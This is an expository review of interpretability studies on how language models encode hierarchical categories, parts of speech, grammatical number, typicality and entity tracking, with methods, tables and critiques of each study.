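An entity such as Babe Ruth has no single unembedding vector, because the name takes several tokens. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) developed Linear Hierarchical Encoding, a method that handles such names and also works in intermediate layers. They tested it on hierarchies of persons, organisms, organisations, locations and research topics.

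The method starts from a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of". It takes the hidden state s at the last token of the child's name in one layer, and the average state o over the parent's name, "Japan", in a later layer. The model's own computation from s to o is complicated, but near any particular s a linear map approximates it:

o ≈ Ws + b

Sakata and colleagues averaged these local approximations over many examples to get one W and b for each domain and level of the hierarchy. They then inverted the map to go from the parent's state back to the earlier layer. Averaging the results over a parent's children gives a direction v for "part of Japan" or, in another domain, "is a baseball player".

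They measured two things. Accuracy is how often the correct parent's direction has the largest dot product with the child's state. "Causality" is how often an intervention succeeds. To change a child's parent from c to c′, they edited its state in every layer:

h ← h + β‖h‖(v_c′ − v_c)

Here β sets the strength of the edit, and ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state. The edit succeeds if the model then gives c′ a higher probability than c. To keep the method from succeeding by memorising parts of the tree, the researchers fitted the maps on some branches and tested them on others, for example fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa. They kept only relations that the model already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test.

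For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy averaged 0.75 and causality 0.56 across the five domains. A standard linear classifier scored 0.55 and 0.35. Edits of the same size in random directions almost never worked (0.0014), so the effect doesn't just come from disturbing the model. The next table gives accuracy, then causality, for three of the domains, on examples that all four models answered correctly.

| Model | Persons | Organisms | Research topics |
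|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.90 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.35 | 0.62 / 0.19 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.12 | 0.58 / 0.12 |

In Qwen3 14B, the method reads an organism's parent category correctly 80% of the time, but editing along the same directions succeeds only 12% of the time. The model may rely on other directions, or on a non-linear form of the same information. The test for success is fairly lenient, since the new parent c′ only has to rank above the original parent c. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits made the new parent rank first among all candidates in 31% of cases, up from 1%.

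A single map for all domains and levels still reached an accuracy of 0.66 in Llama 3.1 8B, but causality dropped to 0.36. When Sakata and colleagues fitted a map on one domain and used it in another, accuracy often stayed high, but edits made with the map mostly failed. This suggests that the model has no general "is a kind of" direction that works equally well for athletes and for birds. Type constraints apply across such domains. For example, the subject of "slept" can be a golfer or a rodent, so a model that enforces the constraint needs something the two have in common.

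Because the categories are nested, changing an entity's parent category should also change its grandparent. Sakata and colleagues edited the Israeli city of Tiberias towards Morocco, and Llama then favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia, though no separate edit targeted the regions or continents. Across the locations where all three levels should have changed, the edits succeeded for 30% of countries, 56% of regions and 63% of continents. The continent changed more often than the country, so the model can't simply be working out the continent from the new country. Park and colleagues' geometry may explain this. If the direction for Morocco contains a component for Africa, and the one for Israel contains a component for Asia, swapping them changes the continent too. If the two countries share a continent, its component cancels out. When Sakata and colleagues edited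 Tokyo and other places towards a country in the same region, the region and continent stayed the same 85% of the time, but a simpler method that rarely changed anything did slightly better, at 87%.

Locations are an awkward test of category nesting because Tokyo is part of Japan, not a kind of Japan. Persons and organisms are closer to the categories used in type constraints, but the method's choices for them at different levels of the hierarchy don't always agree. For "dolphin", it picked Cetacea at one level and fish at the next.

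### Inclusion as shared attributes

A category can also be defined by the attributes its members share. Anything with all the attributes of a bird is a bird, and an eagle has those and some more, so birds include eagles. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, used this idea to infer from a model's vectors whether one category includes another.

Each attribute, such as "has feathers", gets a direction and a threshold. Everything on one side of the threshold has the attribute, and a category is the region where all its attributes hold. Because the boundaries are fuzzy in practice, Xiong gives each category a profile π, a list of its average dot products with the attribute directions, scaled to length 1. The score for "A is a kind of B" is

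Inclusion(A ⊑ B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m))

The sums run over all attributes m, σ is the sigmoid, and φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ). This is a weighted average of how strongly A has each attribute, with the most weight on the attributes that are strongest in B.

With only two attributes, "has feathers" and "hunts", the profile for "eagle" might be (0.7, 0.7) and the one for "bird" (0.7, −0.7). "An eagle is a bird" scores 0.67, because eagles are strong on both attributes. "A bird is an eagle" scores 0.50, because "hunts" now carries as much weight as "has feathers" and birds in general are weak on "hunts". Inclusion requires this asymmetry, which an ordinary similarity score lacks.

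Xiong tested the score on WordNet's "is a" relations. With Llama 3.1 8B, F1 was 77.1 for animals, 70.4 for plants and 69.6 for the abstract domain of cognition, while random directions scored around 50. A baseline that estimated the attribute directions more crudely reached 66.7 for animals. The full method usually did better than this baseline, but for plants in Mistral 7B it scored 57.1 and the baseline scored 60.5.

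A lattice is a structure in which any two categories have a narrowest category that includes both and a broadest category that falls under both. Xiong's proof shows that any table of objects and attributes produces one, so its existence is not a discovery about language models. The experiments can test whether the lattice matches WordNet's. Some examples look right. For the category that includes both "dog" and "wolf", the top terms were "predator", "animal" and "canine". But for the category that falls under both "horse" and "zebra", the top terms were "horse", "pony" and "stallion", none of which is a zebra. The attributes and their labels came from another language model, GPT-4o, so part of the score measures agreement between models.

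### What word co-occurrence predicts

"Tree" appears near "plant" in text more often than it appears near "organism". Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argued that such regularities are enough to explain the geometry. They began with word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it. For words i and j, they measured co-occurrence by

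M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

P_ij is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if the words were independent. M is positive when the words occur together more often than chance. On average, M falls roughly exponentially with d, the number of WordNet links between the words. Nava and Wyart used the curve 1.967·e^(−1.235d) for their example tree of organisms.

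Word2vec's vectors come from the main eigenvectors of M, which are the patterns that account for most of its structure. Take just four words: flower, tree, bird and fish. Flower and tree are two links apart, as are bird and fish, and a plant and an animal are four links apart. The curve gives 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.166 at two links and 0.014 at four. The eigenvectors and their eigenvalues, which measure how much of the structure each one accounts for, are then:

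| Pattern | flower | tree | bird | fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all alike | + | + | + | + | 2.16 |
| plants against animals | + | + | − | − | 2.11 |
| flower against tree | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| bird against fish | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1.80 |

The eigenvalue is lower when a pattern gives opposite signs to words that often occur together. Separating plants from animals lowers it only a little, because words for plants seldom occur with words for animals, while separating a flower from a tree lowers it more. Nava and Wyart proved that broad splits come before finer ones in any complete binary tree, provided that M depends only on distance, stays positive and falls as distance grows.

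They compared the predicted patterns with real vectors for many small trees from WordNet. Both word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the prediction much better than shuffled vectors did. They repeated Park and colleagues' test on vectors calculated from the fitted curve. The step from parent to child was nearly orthogonal to the parent, as in Gemma. It was not exactly orthogonal, even though these vectors contain no noise.

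Park and colleagues derived right angles from the requirement that a vector for "animal" should change nothing else. Right angles alone aren't evidence that a model has organised its categories to meet this requirement, or that it has a special mechanism for hierarchy. They also appear in word2vec, which has no layers that could steer anything, and vectors calculated from a simple curve show nearly the same pattern.

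Nava and Wyart's evidence doesn't settle their further conclusion that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". They derived the vectors in the orthogonality test from WordNet distances and a fitted curve, so the vectors already encoded WordNet's tree. The link to real text is the finding that co-occurrence falls, on average, as WordNet distance increases. And Gemma learned by predicting words, for which co-occurrence is useful, so a category structure could both reflect co-occurrence and help with prediction.

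The two accounts are mostly compatible. Nava and Wyart explain how the arrangement could arise, and Park and colleagues explain what it would allow a model to do. Whatever its origin, the arrangement affects the output, because each next-word score is a dot product with that word's unembedding vector. If the vectors for animal words share a component, an earlier layer can raise all their scores at once. The accounts disagree about whether the right angles are exact. In the co-occurrence account they are only approximate, so a vector for "animal" should slightly change the odds between kinds of animal. The measurements in Gemma are consistent with this, but also with exact right angles and some estimation error.

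Co-occurrence is a less complete explanation for the middle layers. The theory gives each word a fixed vector and leaves out ambiguous words, whereas a hidden state depends on the context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, found that changing the context moves each word's vector differently. They also found that different models arrange concepts similarly, and that co-occurrence can't fully explain why, although they didn't study hierarchies. Co-occurrence could explain why a hidden state for Babe Ruth contains information about baseball, but not why editing that information works well in Llama 3.2 3B and poorly in Qwen3 14B.

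For type constraints, the co-occurrence account predicts that a narrow category such as "beverage" should be harder to read than a broad one such as "animate", because finer splits have smaller eigenvalues and noise should blur them more easily. It also suggests testing with associated words, which is harder than testing with random ones. "Mug" often appears near "coffee" and "leash" near "dog", but "mug" is not a valid object of "drink", nor "leash" of "frighten". If a vector for "beverage" gives "mug" a high score, it has captured which words appear near beverages rather than which words name them, and a model relying on it would accept "She drank the mug".

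## Where linguistic categories fit what models learn

A probe trained on labelled examples finds whatever boundary fits the labels, so a good score for "person" has three possible explanations. The model may have learned the category as linguists define it. It may have learned a similar category with gradual boundaries or different members, such as "things that can own property", which includes companies. Or it may have learned neither, and the probe may have combined many weak cues to fit the labels.

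These explanations make different predictions. If the model has formed the category, methods that don't use labels should find it, and changing it inside the model should change the output accordingly. If the model has formed a related category instead, those methods should find that one, and it should differ from the linguists' category in the same places each time. If the probe imposes the category, it should appear only when the probe is trained on labels for it.

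### Categories from a yes-or-no task

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, trained a probe only to decide whether a phrase was an entity, and left it to sort the entities into unlabelled classes. An ordinary probe for this task has one weight vector. Theirs has one for each of N = 32 classes:

p(entity|h) = sigmoid(log Σ exp(wᵢ·h))

Here h is a vector computed from the phrase's hidden states, and the sum runs over the classes. If S is the sum, the formula simplifies to S/(1 + S). With only three classes and scores of 2, −1 and −3, the exponentials are 7.39, 0.37 and 0.05, so S is 7.81 and the probability is 0.89. The phrase goes into the class with the highest score, which here contributes 95% of the sum. The probe is trained only on the yes-or-no answer, so no label indicates that two people's names belong in the same class.

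Such a probe could put every entity in one class. To prevent this, Michael and colleagues added two terms to the training objective, one that rewards using many classes and one that rewards assigning each entity confidently to a single class. These terms will make the probe produce several classes whatever the model has learned, so the evidence about the model is which entities the probe groups together.

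They compared the classes with the categories in OntoNotes 5, the dataset that EMBER used. The table gives the F1 score for each category.

| Annotated category | BERT-large | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Percentage | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Organisation | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Person | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Event | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Law | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Language | 0.01 | 0.01 |

BERT's classes matched dates well and organisations moderately well. ELMo had a clear class for people, while BERT grouped people with nationalities and places such as countries and cities. Michael and colleagues suggest that this may be because BERT splits rare names into pieces. Across all categories, both models scored 0.50, compared with 0.26 for BERT's input vectors, which don't depend on context.

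Numbers were the clearest mismatch. OntoNotes separates cardinals ("three") from ordinals ("third"), but both models grouped small cardinals, up to about seven, with the ordinals instead of the larger cardinals. This may be partly because writers usually spell out small numbers and use digits for large ones. The pattern held in all five training runs, so it seems to be a real division in the hidden states that the annotation lacks.

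Michael and colleagues describe their test as having high specificity but low power. A match is strong evidence that the model represents a category, because the probe had to find the category without labels for it. But the probe could miss categories that the model does represent, such as laws or languages, if the way it represents them doesn't help to separate entities from other phrases, so a miss is only weak evidence that a category is absent. The labels had a small influence, since the researchers used them in preliminary runs to choose the weights for the two extra terms.

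### One sentence, several sets of labels

Michael and colleagues also applied the method to semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. Their labels came from PropBank, where ARG0 is roughly the doer and ARG1 the thing affected. The labels were equivalent to about 9 equally common roles, while BERT's classes were equivalent to 19 and ELMo's to 22. For ARG0 in BERT, precision was 0.52, but recall was only 0.17 because the doers were spread over many classes.

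Linguistic resources differ in how finely they divide semantic roles. In "Mary bought a car", Mary is ARG0 in PropBank, an Agent in VerbNet and a Buyer in FrameNet. VerbNet uses about 30 roles that have the same meaning for every verb, while FrameNet defines separate roles for each kind of situation. A model that distinguishes buyers from singers would therefore match FrameNet's categories better than PropBank's.

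Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, tested whether the choice of annotation scheme affects what a probe finds. They used English and German texts annotated under three schemes. For the same words, the English probes chose among 5 PropBank labels, 23 VerbNet labels or 189 FrameNet labels. Each probe's input was a weighted mixture of multilingual BERT's layers, and the weights, learned during training, show which layers hold the useful information. Because the text and model were the same, differences in the results must come from the labels.

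The results depended on the labeling scheme in ways that made linguistic sense, and even versions of one scheme for different languages gave slightly different results. A claim that BERT represents semantic roles at a certain depth is therefore incomplete without the name of the scheme. Because PropBank's labels stay close to grammar and FrameNet's to meaning, probes for the two may be detecting different information already in the model, rather than creating the roles themselves.

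Kuznetsov and Gurevych also tested semantic proto-roles, which replace role labels with ratings of each participant on properties such as whether it is sentient, acts by choice or gets destroyed. Contrary to earlier reports, a probe could predict these ratings from BERT. For type constraints, these ratings are more useful than ARG0 and ARG1, because "frightened" needs a sentient object and the ARG1 label doesn't guarantee sentience.

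### Categories that share a representation

Categories with separate labels can also overlap inside the model. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) looked for such overlaps in RoBERTa. They trained a small neural network as a probe for 17 parts of speech. Its accuracy was 96% on the real labels and 63% when each word had a random label. The difference, called selectivity, was 33 points.

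They then averaged the hidden states of all words the probe labelled as auxiliaries, such as "has" in "has done". They subtracted this average from the hidden states of verbs and ran the probe again. If the model represented auxiliaries and verbs independently, the probe should still recognise the verbs. They repeated this for other pairs and for dependency relations, the grammatical links between words, such as the one between "black" and "car" in "a black car".

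| Average subtracted | Category tested | Relative fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliaries | Verbs | 53% |
| Verbs | Auxiliaries | 11% |
| Determiners | Nouns | 2% |
| Adverbs | Adverbial-modifier relation | 97% |

Subtracting random vectors had little effect. A category's average also contains whatever the hidden states of all words have in common, but this can't explain the whole pattern, because subtracting the average for determiners barely affected nouns. The 97% figure is less surprising than it looks, since most adverbial modifiers are adverbs. The result for auxiliaries and verbs is more informative because the two categories overlap asymmetrically, which a flat list of 17 labels can't represent.

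In XLM-R, a multilingual model, Starace and colleagues took the average representation of each part of speech in English and subtracted it from the representations of Italian words of the same kind. A probe's accuracy on the Italian words fell by about 70% on average, so the representation of a noun or a verb is partly independent of the language. This suggests that the model has learned a real category rather than a list of memorised words. However, the experiment didn't test whether the model's own predictions changed.

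### Parts of speech in sparse features

Sparse autoencoders also learn without labels. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) found groups of features rather than a single feature active on every noun and on nothing else, which one might hope to see if a model had a neat category of nouns.

One study took English text labelled with 17 parts of speech and decomposed the hidden states at layer 30 of Llama 3 8B into 131,072 possible features. For each part of speech, it trained a linear probe on the features and ranked them by their weights in the probe. It then added features to a group, starting from the top of the ranking, until 95% of the words in that category had at least one active feature from the group. The 17 groups contained 498 features in total, of which 12% belonged to more than one group.

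A classifier that used only these features labelled 88% of words correctly. When the researchers replaced all 498 with random features, accuracy fell to 24%. When they instead gave each word form a random label, the classifier reached 54%, so memorising words can explain only part of the score. But a classifier that used the model's input vectors also reached 88%. Those vectors are the same for "drink" the noun and "drink" the verb, so a score of 88% doesn't require features that reflect how a sentence uses a word. A classifier that used the full hidden states at layer 30 reached 92%.

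On new text, most groups were active on at least 95% of the words in their own category, but they were often active on other words too. Bondielli and colleagues measured this overlap by dividing how often a category's own group was active on its words by the total for all 17 groups. The result would be 1 if no other group were active and 0.06 if all were equally active. The average was 0.27, so nearly three other groups were typically active on a word. The measure exaggerates the overlap somewhat, because a single active feature is enough for a whole group to count as active.

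Many of the overlaps make sense. Features for adjectives were often active on nouns, and "after" and "since" can be either prepositions or conjunctions. Categories with few members, such as determiners, needed fewer features than nouns or verbs. Bondielli and colleagues caution that this doesn't necessarily mean the model has a sharper concept of a determiner, since one feature per word would be enough to cover so few words.

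### Grammatical number

Bondielli and colleagues didn't intervene on their features, so their results don't show whether Llama uses them. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) ran an intervention test for singular and plural in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. Using pairs of sentence openings such as "The man in the park" and "The men in the park", they copied the value of one feature at the subject of one opening into the other. Then they measured how much the model preferred singular to plural forms of 367 verbs.

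The effect is expressed as a share of the original difference between the two openings, where 0 means the swap does nothing and 1 means it has the same effect on the verb as changing the noun itself. The table gives the strongest feature of each model's input vectors for openings like the two above.

| Model | Plural feature removed from "men" | Plural feature added to "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.63 | 0.26 |
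| Gemma 2 2B | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.67 |

These are large effects for single features. Nearly all the number features that passed the researchers' threshold marked the plural, and across the three models' input vectors only one marked the singular. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark nouns as plural and treat the singular as the default. This agrees with a long-standing view in linguistics that the plural is the marked number, though it differs from a grammar with two equal values. The autoencoders may exaggerate the asymmetry, because they can use only a few features at a time and marking only the less common value takes one fewer.

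Pythia also had features that marked plural nouns but had no effect on the verb, so number could be decoded from features that the model didn't use for agreement. Another feature strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers set it to a high value, but Pythia didn't normally use it for the kind of agreement they were testing. An intervention can therefore succeed with a feature that the model doesn't rely on in that context.

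In Pythia, plural features also differed by entity category. One responded most strongly to words for people and groups of people, such as "women", "farmers", "companies" and "governments". Another responded most strongly to words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third to words related to art, learning and religion, such as "poets", "churches" and "songs". These differences may reflect how the model organises nouns, but they may also come from the autoencoders, which Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect of splitting some features that belong together. In the two larger models, one plural feature was dominant in every kind of sentence they tested.

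### Typical members

In experiments in the 1970s, people rated how typical items were of their categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared their ratings for 1,049 items in 34 categories with the vectors of more than 40 models.

They first grouped the items by vector similarity, using the human labels only to set the number of groups. They then compared the groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. AMI averaged about 0.45 for input vectors and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size, and word2vec's fixed vectors scored nearly as high as the best layers of modern models. No probe was trained on the categories, so their rough boundaries must already be present in the vectors.

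The order of typicality within each category was much harder to recover. If a model represented typicality as people do, the vector for "bird" should be closer to the vector for "robin" than to the one for "penguin". For most models, the rank correlation between similarity and human typicality ratings was below 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order. Like Shachar and colleagues' similarity scores, this low correlation doesn't rule out a direction for typicality that a trained probe could find.

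Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, asked whether sparse autoencoder features match the human data better. They put each word into the sentence "This is a ___." and recorded which features were active on the word. The similarity of two words was the number of features they shared, divided by the number active on either word. If "robin" and "sparrow" each had 60 active features and shared 40, the similarity would be 40/80 = 0.5. The table gives the AMI at the best layer and, for features, with the best autoencoder available for each model.

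| Model | Hidden states | Sets of features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 |

In the Gemma models, features recovered the category boundaries about as well as hidden states did, but they did less well in the other models. The Gemma scores had an advantage because each Gemma model had six autoencoders to choose from. Correlations with typicality were close to zero for most categories.

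For input vectors, Bolik and colleagues measured an AMI of 0.06 to 0.12, far below the 0.45 that Shani and colleagues reported. The two studies used different clustering algorithms and partly different models, which may explain some of the gap. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the two.

### Sets of features change with the context

If each feature stood for one property, the features active on "shovel" should stay active in "yellow shovel", since a yellow shovel is still a shovel, and some features for the colour should be added. Bolik and colleagues tested this with 200 nouns, adding up to five adjectives to each and looking only at the noun's tokens. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's original features were no longer active, and the loss grew with the number of adjectives.

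The losses occurred both in autoencoders that allow only a fixed number of active features, where a new feature has to displace an old one, and in autoencoders without that limit. The losses were similar in a type of autoencoder designed to stop specific features from replacing general ones, so replacement is unlikely to be the main cause. In a toy model whose true features were known, sufficiently wide autoencoders mostly kept the features of each part when two parts were combined.

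The model may still have the information. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the features that disappeared had been active at an earlier layer. On the noun itself, most of these had fallen to around zero rather than a strongly negative value, so a small change in the hidden state could have switched them off.

The count also treats all features alike. The model's representation of a shovel could lose half its features and still keep the ones that mark it as a tool, but the study doesn't report whether this happens. The instability is mainly a problem for methods that recognise a category by a fixed set of features, such as a monitor that checks for the same active features at every mention of a tool.

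### How well each explanation fits

The evidence that models form linguistic categories is strongest for grammatical number. Number appears in features learned without labels, and changing those features changes the verb. The category also extends beyond English, since the feature in Pythia that most strongly promotes plural verbs such as "are" also promotes French "sont" and Portuguese "são". The evidence for dates in BERT and persons in ELMo is weaker, because Michael and colleagues didn't intervene on those categories.

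For other categories, much of a probe's score comes from the labels it is given. When Michael and colleagues gave a BERT probe the full set of entity labels, it scored an F1 of 0.87, against 0.48 in a similar run without them. For dependency relations, the scores were 0.84 and 0.22. The low power of their test accounts for some of the difference, but the results give little evidence that BERT sorts dependency relations as linguists do. They also give little evidence that it does so for events, laws and languages.

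Studies most often find that models learn categories similar to linguistic ones but not identical to them. Small numbers are grouped with ordinals, doers are split into many kinds, and parts of speech overlap. Such a finding is more convincing when it appears in more than one model, as the grouping of small numbers did in BERT and ELMo. The division of plurals into people, objects and the arts is less certain because it comes from one small model. The typicality results are evidence against models grading category membership as humans do, but models could still grade it in some other way.

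For type constraints, a related category may fit better than the textbook one. "Bought" accepts companies and governments as well as people, and Pythia's plural feature for people also covers all three. A model could therefore reject a laptop as a buyer without having a clean category of animate things. This affects how to test a probe or circuit for animacy and how to search for features that mark type violations. Test nouns that include only people and objects can't distinguish "animate" from "able to buy". Adding companies, which can buy but aren't alive, and mice, which are alive but can't buy, would separate the two.

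## Following an entity and its category through a text

A text might begin "The apple is in Box 1. The hammer is in Box 2. Move the apple to Box 2." To continue "Box 2 contains the", a model has to combine facts from several sentences. This is called entity tracking, and it doesn't require information about what kind of thing an apple is. To continue "She opened Box 2 and ate the", the model also needs the categories, because the hammer is in the box too and isn't edible. Researchers have mostly tested whether models track where entities are, so the evidence on whether they also track their categories is indirect.

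### Early probes of whole situations

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether hidden states represent the situation a text has described so far. They further trained BART and T5, early transformers in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output, on two kinds of text. Alchemy contains instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and TextWorld contains transcripts of a game in which the player opens chests and picks up keys. A linear probe then predicted facts from the hidden states, such as how much green liquid a beaker held or whether a chest was open.

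The table gives the percentage of cases in which every fact was right, either about one entity (in TextWorld, sometimes a pair) or about the whole situation.

| Method | Alchemy, one entity | Alchemy, whole situation | TextWorld, one entity | TextWorld, whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on T5 without the further training | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
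| Probe on an untrained transformer | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

The scores for whole situations are low partly because errors accumulate. Alchemy has seven beakers, and a probe that independently got each one right 75.5% of the time would get all seven right about 14% of the time. The baselines also do fairly well on single entities, since most instructions don't change most beakers.

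In Alchemy, the information about a beaker was in the tokens that described that beaker. In TextWorld, the information about an entity was more spread out. When the probe read facts about one entity from mentions of another, its score for single entities fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%.

Li and colleagues also took a text that emptied the first beaker and replaced its hidden states for the second beaker's description with those from a text that emptied the second. No real text had produced this combination, but 75.4% of the instructions T5 then generated made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two texts without the copying. T5 therefore used these hidden states to generate instructions.

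One of the TextWorld properties was "edible", which is close to a type constraint because "eat" requires an edible object. But the scores combine "edible" with properties that change during the game, such as "open". An apple normally stays edible throughout, so the probe could predict this property from the word "apple" alone.

The encoders in BART and T5 read in both directions, so the hidden states for a beaker's first description can reflect what happens to it later. Most current language models read from left to right, so their hidden state for "apple" in the first sentence can't change when a later sentence moves the apple. These models need some way to locate the right earlier tokens.

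### Labels that link an entity to its attributes

In "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", a model has to connect Alice with Laos and not with Peru. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, describe each hidden state as a sum of two parts:

state at "Alice" = f(Alice) + b(0)

state at "Laos" = f′(Laos) + b′(0)

The f part represents the word's content, and the b part labels the pair the word belongs to. Bob and Peru have the label 1 instead of 0. The labels for a name and its country are different vectors, but the model can match them.

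They looked for these labels in Tulu 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. They first removed the difference between the two labels, after which the model matched countries to names no better than chance. Then they calculated which small changes to the hidden states would restore the link, and found that changing 50 of the 5,120 dimensions was enough. In texts with three names, swapping only this part of the hidden states between two of the names also swapped the countries the model matched to them. Swapping random sets of dimensions couldn't do this without also changing the content.

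This suggests that the category belongs to the content and not to the label. But the researchers exchanged names only with names and countries only with countries. These exchanges would leave any category information in the 50 dimensions unchanged, so the test can't rule out that the dimensions contain it. The researchers also found that different expressions for the same person share a label, which could let a model find a category stated at one mention when it reaches another.

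Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a model uses such labels to answer a question. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Llama 3 70B finds what is in Carla's cup in four steps:

1. Each character, container and drink gets an ordering label, such as "first character" or "second drink".
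2. The hidden state at "coffee" takes in copies of the labels for Carla and the cup, alongside coffee's own label.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their labels reach the final token. Attention matches them to the copies at "coffee" and brings back the label "second drink".
4. In later layers, attention uses "second drink" to return to the same token, and this time it brings back the word "coffee".

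Evidence for the last two steps comes from patching. The researchers wrote a second story with new drinks and the opposite order of characters, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the final token's hidden state from this story into the original one. Copying it after layer 56 made the model output "tea". Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model output "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but not the right answer to either story. In those layers, the hidden state contained the label "first drink" but not yet a particular drink.

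The labels for drinks are separate from those for characters, so they contain some information about the kind of thing they refer to, but that information may not be the category. In these stories, every character is a person and everything that fills a container is a drink, so a label that seems to mean "second drink" could equally mean "second thing that filled something". Telling the two apart would require a story in which something other than a drink fills a container, such as coins in a cup.

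### Three ways to find an entity again

Ordering labels work well for two or three pairs but poorly for long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that models supplement them with two other mechanisms. They used pairs of texts. For example, the original text might be "Ana likes soup, Ben likes rice, Cal likes figs, Dee likes corn. What does Dee like?" and the second "Ben likes soup, Ana likes figs, Cal likes rice, Dee likes corn. What does Ana like?" They copied the final token's hidden state from the second text into the original, just before the model retrieves the answer. The model's new answer shows what the hidden state contained.

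| Mechanism | What the copied state contains | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | rice |
| Lexical | the pair with Ana | soup |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "figs" | figs |

A left-to-right model needs the reflexive mechanism, which points directly to the answer, because the hidden state at a word can't contain anything about the words after it. If "Ana" comes before "figs" in the text and the question is "Who likes figs?", the model can't find Ana by searching for a name whose hidden state contains "figs".

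To check that the copied state held a pointer and not the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied it from a second text whose answer didn't occur in the original. If Ana likes cheese in the second text, for example, the pointer matches nothing in the original. As they expected, the model didn't give the second text's answer. It did when they copied the state from one layer later, because by then the model had retrieved the word.

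With 20 groups of entities, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. In the middle, position explained only about 20% of the answers, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The researchers described the score for each group i with a formula:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the three mechanisms select, and the w terms are weights. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and the curve is wider for groups in the middle of the list. Each pair of square brackets equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The positional mechanism therefore gives some support to neighbouring groups, while each of the other two supports exactly one group.

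The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions based on position alone, without the bell curve, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from assuming that all groups were equally likely. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

The lexical and reflexive mechanisms depend on particular words, so they could carry those words' categories. The experiments don't show whether they do, because all the possible answers to a question came from one category, and even a wrong answer was in the right category. A model might be less likely to confuse two neighbouring entities if one were a food and the other a city.

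### When the text changes the situation

In the studies so far, left-to-right models only had to retain facts that stayed true. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses texts that describe the contents of seven boxes and then report objects being added, removed or moved. Each text ends with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". A model could update a record of all the boxes after every sentence, or wait until the last sentence shows which box matters.

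Linear probes were trained on the hidden state at the final "the" in CodeLlama 13B, a model for writing programs. For each of 100 objects, one probe predicted which box the object was in, if any. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, where guessing gives about 12%. Other probes predicted only whether the object was in the box named at the end, and they were right nearly 90% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The hidden state at the final token therefore encodes the contents of the named box well, but doesn't consistently encode the contents of all the boxes.

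CodeLlama didn't seem to work through the changes one at a time in successive layers either. If it had, the box's earlier contents should have been easiest to read in earlier layers, and they weren't. The information about the other boxes is still in the tokens of the earlier sentences, where attention can reach it, but there is no single place where a linear probe can read the result of all the changes.

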